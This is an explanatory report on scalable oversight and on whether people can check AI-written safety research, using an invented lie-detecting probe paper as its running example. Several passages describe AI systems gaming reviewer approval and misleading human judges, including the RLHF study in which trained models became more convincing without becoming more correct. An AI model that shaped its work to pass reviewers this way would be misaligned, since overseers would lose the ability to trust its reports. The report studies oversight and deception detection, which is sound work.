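# Scalable oversight and the expertise needed to judge AI research

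## What does it mean to oversee AI research, and why must oversight scale?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. The term also covers the proposed methods for doing so. The problem first arose in training, but it now extends to science because AI systems write most of the new code at several AI companies and run a growing share of the experiments, including those meant to establish whether AI is safe. Somebody still has to decide whether the experiments support the conclusions drawn from them.

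Developers use human judgments to train AI models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the training process adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that laboratories hire workers to make these comparisons. Supervisors can also provide correct labels or written critiques. In each case, the model learns what its supervisors reward, including any mistakes they miss. If raters approve a wrong proof because they cannot spot the flaw, training makes similar proofs more likely.

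Overseeing research means reading a result and deciding whether to believe it and act on it, for instance by changing how the next model is trained or by releasing a model to the public. This report calls whoever makes that decision, person or model, the judge. For now, most judges are people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists knowing which results to trust among the advantages humans still have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) likewise describes people judging which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system.

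When an AI system does the research, the verdict on its paper settles what the laboratory believes and may also be used as feedback to train the system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute write about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They point out that training on human approval pushes an agent towards research that looks correct to its reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to catch.

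### Two definitions and two gaps

Dario Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described it as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

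The 2016 and 2022 definitions describe different problems. Under the 2016 definition, the supervisor may be able to judge any single piece of work but lacks the time to judge all of it, so the remedies reduce the amount of human feedback needed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns mostly from unlabelled data and needs an expert's feedback only now and then. Under the 2022 definition, more time may not help, because the supervisor lacks knowledge or skill that the system has. The 2021 paper describes the same change, saying that at some point the designers of very capable systems can no longer tell whether a system is acting in their interest, and that saving human effort then stops being the main concern.

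Later writers often combine the two difficulties. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 authors with the question of how to supervise systems whose abilities exceed those of their evaluators. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, groups the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the system does under one heading. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses only the complexity, as one would expect of work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

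The volume gap is the amount of AI-produced work that competent people don't have time to check. The difficulty gap is the difference between the ability needed to judge a piece of work correctly and the ability the available judges have, however long they spend on it. A rough test is whether a reviewer could judge a single paper correctly if given another month. If so, the problem was volume rather than difficulty.

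In practice the gaps overlap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a person with full information but too little time or attention is, in effect, working with partial information, and that people give poor feedback on hard examples even when they have all the time they need. Bowman and colleagues deliberately used this overlap. In one experiment, they gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The time limit let ordinary literate adults stand in for people who could not judge the answers unaided. An expert who has to approve forty papers by Friday may be in much the same position.

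Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to that much output. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Nothing in his remark suggests that he couldn't read the code, so their prediction seems right for code. It is less convincing for claims about whether a model is safe, where Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is already unreliable.

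### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The disagreement depends partly on the kind of task under review. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy.

A crisp task, such as writing the code for a specified experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt has met them. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

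A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell at a glance. The most important research example here is deciding what a measurement on a model shows about its alignment. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so they measure an observable proxy for the property they care about and then judge how far to trust the proxy.

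The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a laboratory could offset scattered, independent mistakes by hiring more reviewers. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a larger panel will reach the same wrong answer with more confidence.

Tasks that look crisp can also depend on judgement. Automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches for ways to make another model misbehave, produces a count of failures, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it involves many judgement calls: which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A reviewer who sees only the final count accepts all of those decisions without checking them.

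That is the reason for distinguishing between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. Output evaluation looks at the finished thing, whether a proof, a program or a paper. Process evaluation looks at how it came about, including the experiments that the agent ran and left out. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of an error that a reader of the paper alone would miss. An agent building a test of whether a model schemes against its developers might name the file "scheming_test.py", and so tip off the model under test. The results table would look entirely normal. (A third possibility is to examine the people: Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, oral examinations of whether those responsible for a piece of research understand it.)

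Process evaluation makes the volume gap worse for a reviewer who is short of time, because the record of the process is usually much longer than the output.

### How much of AI research AI systems now do

The best-known figures come from the laboratories. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included, and outsiders have questioned claims of that size. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast to that effect in March 2025. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the 90% claim untrue at the time. The May 2026 figure is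 later and more narrowly defined, so it doesn't directly conflict with that assessment.

Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But quantity is what matters for oversight, because reviewers have to get through all of that code. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

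In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that covers research work beyond coding. It rates work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means a person describes in broad terms what is wanted, then supervises while Claude does most of the job. On more than 90% of the work, Claude does at least large chunks under close human direction, and it does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

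Under that definition, the supervising human may do a great deal or very little. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person has to supervise, correct course and approve, but that none of this requires understanding the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for the measurement, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

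In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it analysed more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. This is process evaluation on a very large scale, but Mint describes its purpose as catching threats and worrying behaviour, so a badly chosen control group in an honest experiment would not be grounds for a flag.

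OpenAI's main claim is that it now has an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under people's direction and can handle "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Well-defined tasks fall towards the crisp end of the spectrum. In the same month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

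OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) gives newer and more sobering figures, as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the running of a trained model. An AI intern that can do some tasks lasting days, with direction, may still need help on more than half of those lasting an afternoon, and its supervisor has to work out which ones.

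The companies reported all these numbers themselves and have a commercial interest in how they look. On 5 November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a partial outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of any acceleration is due to AI, which is different from the share of work that Claude leads. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, as well as interviews with staff, and estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's wide uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautioned that the speed-up might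 be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Surveying employees is not an easy substitute for the redacted evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing problems including the sample size and the framing of the questions. The direction of all these figures is consistent enough to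 believe, but their exact values deserve less trust.

### An example: the lie-detecting probe

An invented case will make the later arguments easier to follow. Suppose an AI agent writes a paper claiming that a probe can detect when a language model lies. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. In the simplest version the activations form a list of numbers *h*. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

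p(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. To find *w* and *b*, the agent instructs the model to answer some factual questions truthfully and others falsely, records the activations each time, and fits the probe to tell the two sets apart. It then tests the probe on questions that weren't used in the fitting. The paper reports 96% accuracy and concludes that the probe detects lying.

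AI lie detectors would be valuable if they could expose dishonesty even in superintelligent systems. *Safetywashing* (2024) mentions this hope but lists it under "dubious intuitive arguments". Bowkis and colleagues count probes of this general kind among the proxies that alignment research has to rely on.

A safety team must now decide whether to use the probe on the company's next model. Rerunning the code to check the 96% result is a crisp task. Whether a false answer given on instruction counts as a lie is a fuzzy question, and two careful people could disagree about it. It is even harder to tell whether the probe would work on a more capable model that misleads people without being told to, because the team has no labelled examples of such lies to test it on.

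The paper also leaves out how the agent arrived at its result. The agent may have fitted one probe, or it may have fitted three hundred, using different layers of the network and different wordings of the instructions, and written up the best one. The code that produces the 96% would run perfectly in either case. The team could find out only by reading the agent's logs, and it has another thirty papers to check.

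## Is research easier to check than to produce?

Most work on scalable oversight assumes that judging research takes much less time and skill than producing it. If so, AI systems can do the research while people concentrate on judging it. But if the assumption fails for the most important research, a laboratory would have to redo the work to know whether to believe it, and would gain little by automating it.

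Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, a field where Leike argued that "evaluation is easier than generation", as it is in many others. (Other writers call these verification and generation.) Under his plan, the system wouldn't have to be fully aligned, because people would mistrust its work by default and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate. He repeated the claim about alignment research in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he called the principle a common theme of the methods proposed for scalable oversight.

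### The case for cheap checking

Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to do. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds sudoku puzzles, as well as websites such as Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to write, though a visitor can quickly see whether they work.

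Leike draws most of his examples from ordinary life. Spectators who could never play at a professional level can see who is winning. Buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Employers spend much less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike thinks promotions and firings would be close to random if those assessments carried no information. He gives nutritional supplements as an exception. Buyers can't tell whether a supplement contains what its label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products are common.

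His evidence about research comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, three for each of four reviewers. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions about accepting the most highly rated papers.

If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers by lottery, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The 77% agreement rate is higher than that, so reviewers do share some signal, as Leike says, but only a modest one. Committees can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same mistakes.

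Leike also argues, without relying on peer review, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to solve it independently. Human research would then face the same difficulty as automated research. This is a good reply to the view that nobody can judge alignment work. But it concerns proposals from people who are trying to get the answer right. A reader who can pick out the best of those may do much worse with proposals from a model that training has shaped to win the reader's approval.

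Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When Leike gave the signature example in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Cryptographers designed digital signatures to be easy to check, and most research papers are not designed that way.

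### What a certificate has that a paper lacks

The formal support for the principle comes from NP, a class of problems in computer science. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every case where the answer is yes has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can check quickly. In symbols, there is a checking procedure *V* such that

the answer for *x* is yes ⇔ there is some certificate *c* for which *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts

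where the length of *c* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. Suppose *x* is a long logical formula and the question is whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. A certificate is one such combination, and *V* simply substitutes the values and works out the result. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some of these problems no quick procedure can find the answers that a quick procedure can check.

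John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people read too much into the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture implies only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. As a counterexample to the general claim, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

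Several commenters objected that this compares writing one program with judging all programs, which is lopsided. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF and debate, argued that a client who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't clearly halt and ask for another. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

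Rejecting unclear work is a good policy for programs and piles of sand because there are plenty of easier cases to ask for instead. It helps less when the customer needs an answer to one particular question. The safety team can reject an unclear paper about whether its lie-detecting probe will work on the next model, but there may be nobody, human or AI, who can write a clear one.

A paper also gives weaker guarantees than an NP certificate. When the true answer is no, every possible certificate fails the check, however clever its author. A false scientific conclusion can have a very persuasive paper behind it. And the check on a certificate settles exactly the question asked, while the checks available for a paper often settle a smaller one. Rerunning the probe's code, for example, settles the 96% but not whether the probe catches lies that nobody asked for. (Formal proofs come closest to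 being certificates, although somebody must still judge whether the theorem is the right one to prove.)

### Yudkowsky's doubt and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that an AI system able to do something decisive for the world's safety would rely on facts that people don't know, so people couldn't trace the consequences of its plans. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. He also doubts that people in the field can judge one another's work. He writes that AI safety lacks a "recognition function to distinguish real progress", so spending a billion dollars on it would produce mostly noise. He thinks even brilliant people from other fields could not tell good work from bad, and neither could their funders.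 He expects his own list of problems to contain mistakes, but he says noticing and fixing them takes the same ability as writing the list unprompted.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is less one-sided than he intends. The thirteenth-century reader couldn't predict the cold air from the drawings but could feel it once somebody had built the machine. People can verify many things by trial that they can't verify by inspection. Leike recognises that evaluation depends on trials, and he calls it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than production without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer may not run the code. This restriction will often apply to safety research on powerful models.

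Yudkowsky's claim about ability is harder to assess. He bases it on having waited years for somebody else to write a list like his, which is thin evidence about a whole field. As a general rule it would be false, since many people can follow a proof they could never have found. It is more plausible as a narrower claim about finding the deep flaws in a line of argument.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that humans couldn't verify such contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in his view verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. Asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise important new ideas without being able to generate them. He also said that checking whether a theory in physics explains the known phenomena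 is easier than inventing it, and cited graphics chips, which a buyer can run experiments on.

Some of his examples came with conditions. Checking software is easier if the reviewer can use it, ask for explanations and get good tests written. Recognising a good machine learning paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, but independent replications or the code can supply it. He thought the principle still held for philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas, but acknowledged that the evidence was less objective. On his account, a reviewer of the probe paper needs at least the code and preferably a replication. A reviewer with only the finished paper and three hours is in a worse position than in any of his favourable examples.

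The two men disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano agrees that companies may be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that answering some of the highest-level questions will therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning rather than experiment.

Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this issue. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes to Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation viable almost everywhere. A commenter objected that "easier than generation" and "easy" are different claims. The distinction matters because checking a piece of superhuman research might take a hundredth of the ability needed to produce it and still be beyond every available reviewer. Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to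 verify, and replied that one such property would be enough if people's survival depended on a system having it.

### A flaw that could be anywhere

In the comments on Wentworth's earlier post, Christiano also argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing papers and catching fraud are easy only because nobody expects the checkers to catch everything. He suggested that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write one either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem.

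A meaningful chance of catching a mistake may well be enough in training, where the same kind of mistake comes up many times and penalizing it sometimes can discourage it. It isn't enough when a single decision to release a model depends on one result.

How long it takes to search for flaws also depends on what the reviewer already knows. Suppose a paper rests on 200 separate decisions, such as which data to exclude, and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who knows where to look examines one decision. A reviewer searching in random order examines about 100 on average before finding the wrong one, and a reviewer with time for only 20 will miss it nine times in ten. If the paper has no flaw, the reviewer must examine all 200 before saying so. If the flaw lies in how two individually sensible decisions combine, there are 19,900 pairs to consider.

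Even a complete check can take much less time than the original work. Leike puts the original work at 1,000 hours. If examining each decision takes a tenth as long as making it, a full review would take 100 hours, but his reviewers spend 12.

An error in a published proof can go unnoticed for years, even when the author isn't trying to fool anybody and any mathematician can read the proof in full. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error.

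This asymmetry also offers some hope, because a critic who claims that a paper contains a flaw can point to it and let others look. Searching for flaws is difficult, so Christiano proposes having AI systems point them out. He had examined entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking code with a hidden fault, and found that laypeople could recognise the faults fairly quickly once shown where to look. Wentworth countered that if there were flaws that people couldn't recognise even then, people would mostly fail to notice that they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none.

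A claim that a paper has no flaws comes with no comparable evidence that a reader can check. One commenter asked Christiano how having an AI repeatedly point out problems for people to fix could ever justify confidence that no problems remain. This process does improve the work, but whether it can justify that confidence depends on how often the AI misses flaws, which people can measure only on work whose flaws they already know.

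### Three kinds of research

How far these arguments apply depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith divides research by how it can be evaluated. His aim is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and he first asks how evaluation could fail even if the AI isn't working against its overseers.

Carlsmith calls research "number-go-up" when the main question is whether a clear quantitative measure improved, as when somebody proposes a new model design and the laboratory tests whether it trains more efficiently. Research on making AI more capable includes a lot of this work. In what he calls normal science, evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, and whether the mathematics is right. This category includes biology and physics, as well as mathematics,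 which has strong methods of checking. Conceptual research covers the remaining questions, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people have to rely on thinking. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

The probe paper involves all three kinds of research. Measuring the probe's accuracy is number-go-up. Testing whether the probe responds to dishonesty, or only to the wording of the instruction to answer falsely, is normal science, and a few more experiments would help settle the question. Deciding whether to trust the probe on a much more capable model is largely conceptual.

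Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate because people have rarely reached agreement or made clear progress on such questions. He is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which resembles other sciences that people already evaluate tolerably well. He adds that other fields trying to automate research will face the same difficulties, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that solutions may arrive only after AI has greatly accelerated its own development and left no time for alignment work. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback.

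Carlsmith says evaluators can judge an AI's output directly or with help from AI, though he doubts that such help will always be enough. For instance, it seems hard to him to get average crowd workers to successfully evaluate new research in string theory. Evaluators can also assess the process that produced the output, in which he includes the AI itself and how its developers trained it. They can study the AI's behaviour, and its internal workings where they have the tools, to predict how it will perform on work they can't check well.

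The two kinds of evaluation work best together. If a laboratory gives its agent fifty research questions whose answers the laboratory already knows, reviewers can judge the outputs to measure how often the agent is right, and read the logs to see what it did when it went wrong. They might find, for example, that it stopped running control experiments once a result looked good. They then know what to look for in the logs of a study whose answer nobody knows. This fails if the agent behaves differently on questions without a checkable answer, so whether its behaviour generalises from one kind of question to the other is itself a research problem. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can be very powerful here even without much ability to look inside the model, provided the AI isn't deliberately distorting the evidence.

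He therefore proposes that laboratories first automate the empirical research they can evaluate, then use large amounts of it to test and improve methods for evaluating the rest. He thinks the approach has "a real shot" but can easily see how it could fail.

Readers of the essay questioned the boundary between normal and conceptual science. One had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to an unstated assumption about what one of the experiments was measuring. A chemical may clear the gap between two cells well before any cell has reabsorbed it. Spotting such an assumption takes conceptual thought, and the commenter expected some empirical alignment papers to contain the same sort of error.

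Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because experiments and mathematics could test it. Once somebody suggests that a measurement is tracking the wrong thing, an experiment can usually test the suggestion. The commenter wasn't satisfied. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. Kempe's readers had the same problem, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't solve it, because somebody must have a suspicion before an experiment can test it.

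Another commenter would have preferred to drop the three categories and discuss only how easy progress is to verify. In this commenter's view, bad ideas in science die out because their opponents can keep gathering evidence until the doubters give in, whereas bad ideas in philosophy can last indefinitely, and their supporters can gain senior positions and hire one another. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted to explain what makes it vary. A third commenter pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities progress by revenue, while alignment researchers must rely on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

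### When the producer learns what passes

How hard research is to check depends on the work itself and on how its producer responds to the checker's verdicts.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 papers, of which 50 are sound, and accepts 90% of the sound papers and 20% of the flawed ones. The reviewer then accepts 45 sound papers and 10 flawed ones, so 18% of the accepted papers are flawed. Now suppose the producer of the papers learns from the verdicts which flaws the reviewer misses. Half of the papers are still sound, but 70% of the flawed ones now pass. The reviewer accepts 45 sound papers and 35 flawed ones, so 44% of the accepted papers are flawed.

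In general, if a share *s* of submissions is sound and the reviewer accepts a fraction *a* of sound papers and *b* of flawed ones, then

flawed share of accepted work = (1 − *s*)*b* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The share of flawed papers that a reviewer passes, *b*, can rise even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose the reviewer passes 10% of papers with conspicuous flaws and 90% of papers with inconspicuous ones. If one flawed paper in eight has an inconspicuous flaw, *b* is 20%. If the producer's mix shifts until three in four do, *b* is 70%. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this concentration of errors, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

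Sending doubtful work back can have a similar effect. If a producer resubmits a flawed paper unchanged, and each review has an independent 20% chance of passing it, the paper has a 67% chance of being accepted within five attempts.

A laboratory that tracked only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 55% to 80% and might well be pleased. The rate would rise by the same amount if the reviewer still caught flaws at the same rate as before and the producer had really improved, to the point where about 86% of its papers were sound.

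| Per 100 submissions | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Total accepted | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 | 10 | 55 | 18% |
| Producer learns which flaws pass | 45 | 35 | 80 | 44% |
| Producer's work improves | 77 | 3 | 80 | 4% |

Distinguishing the last two rows requires ground truth, meaning correct answers that the laboratory knows independently of the reviewer. Wen and colleagues had such answers when they tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train language models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, using the same question collection as Bowman and colleagues. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known answers.

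After the training, the models were better at convincing people they were right but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Those models are old and the judges had limited time, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an unhurried expert would accept a flawed paper from a current system. More time would probably have helped these judges catch more errors, but a laboratory that gave its raters more time during training would also be training its model to satisfy more careful readers.

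## What must a judge of AI safety research know?

Extra time helps reviewers only if they know what to look for. The knowledge they need varies across the parts of a paper, and an excellent judge of one part may be little better than a layperson at the next. To judge a piece of safety research fully, a reviewer has to answer at least six questions.

| Question | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|
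| Is the report clear and complete? | What a full account of such an experiment contains |
| Does the code do what the text says? | Programming, and the common bugs of machine learning |
| Does the design support the conclusion? | What else could have produced the same result |
| Does the measure capture the property named? | What the property is, and how the measure could miss it |
| Is the result new and important? | Earlier work in the field, including what failed |
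| What does it imply for the safety of a real system? | How people use the system, and which decision depends on the result |

Research can pass one of these layers of judgement and fail another. Code can implement exactly what the paper describes and still measure the wrong thing, and a flawless experiment can be irrelevant to whether a company should release its model.

### Where the probe paper could go wrong

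The invented paper about the lie-detecting probe, with its 96% accuracy, could fail at any of these layers.

The paper omits how many probes the agent fitted, which layer of the network the chosen probe reads, and at which point in the answer it reads. A careful reader with a checklist would notice these gaps if the checklist's author knew to ask about them. Someone who has never fitted a probe may not realise that the layer and position were choices. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published probes and normally chose the layer that did best on held-out data. For two probes, this rule picked layers 4 and 5, close to the model's input, so the team chose again using a different dataset and got layers 22 and 36.

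The code could contain a different kind of mistake. The paper states that the test questions were not used to fit the probe. Suppose the agent asked each question ten times, with slightly different instructions, then shuffled the answers and set a fifth of them aside for testing. Nearly every test answer would have close copies in the training data, with the same label, and the probe could score well by memorizing them. Machine-learning engineers call this leakage. They know how common it is and would look early on at the code that splits the data. Someone who read only the paper would have no reason to suspect it.

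The design would still be flawed if the leak were fixed. If the agent requested false answers mostly about geography and true ones mostly about chemistry, the probe could reach 96% by distinguishing the two subjects. An experimentalist from almost any field might catch that, since it resembles giving a drug to the young patients and a placebo to the old ones. Spotting another problem takes some knowledge of language models. Every false answer follows an instruction to answer falsely, and a model's activations contain information about earlier text, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than anything about the answer.

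Von Klinski and colleagues tested published probes for this fault. They had models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and in roles such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, and most probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. Then they placed both answers after the same role-playing prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which answer was true. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one model, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, though a few hardly changed. The shared prompt also makes the false answer more likely and more consistent with the instructions, so removing the clue in the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

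### Deciding what counts as a lie

The agent trained its probe on lies a model was instructed to tell, but the safety team wants to catch lies a model chooses to tell. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test such a detector.

Three researchers at Google DeepMind are interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model that plays a liar on request may only be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so a false answer may be sincere. Other behaviour is closer to a reflex, as when a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular. To tell reflex from strategy, researchers have to vary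 the circumstances, including what the listener seems to believe, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Von Klinski and colleagues define lying more broadly. They count a model as lying when it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, even if it is playing a part, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. A probe could be useful for detecting lies in this sense but useless for detecting strategic deception. A philosopher, or anyone who had tried to label examples by hand, might notice that the invented paper uses one meaning of "lie" without saying so. An engineer who had just confirmed that the code was correct could easily miss it.

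Better labels and tests can narrow the gap. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a false reply as an instructed lie only if the model otherwise answers the same question correctly, which helps to rule out ignorance. The study also includes lies that nobody directly requested, such as a model denying knowledge of something after the user states a harmful purpose.

Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether probes detect disobedience instead of falsehood. They asked a model to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer (13) in the wrong kind of brackets with an incorrect answer (11) in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the incorrect answers in such pairs as more truthful.

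Researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones since at least 2023. Without knowing this, a reader might recommend the paper for its 96% result, but an informed reader would ask what it adds and might be more interested in when the probe fails.

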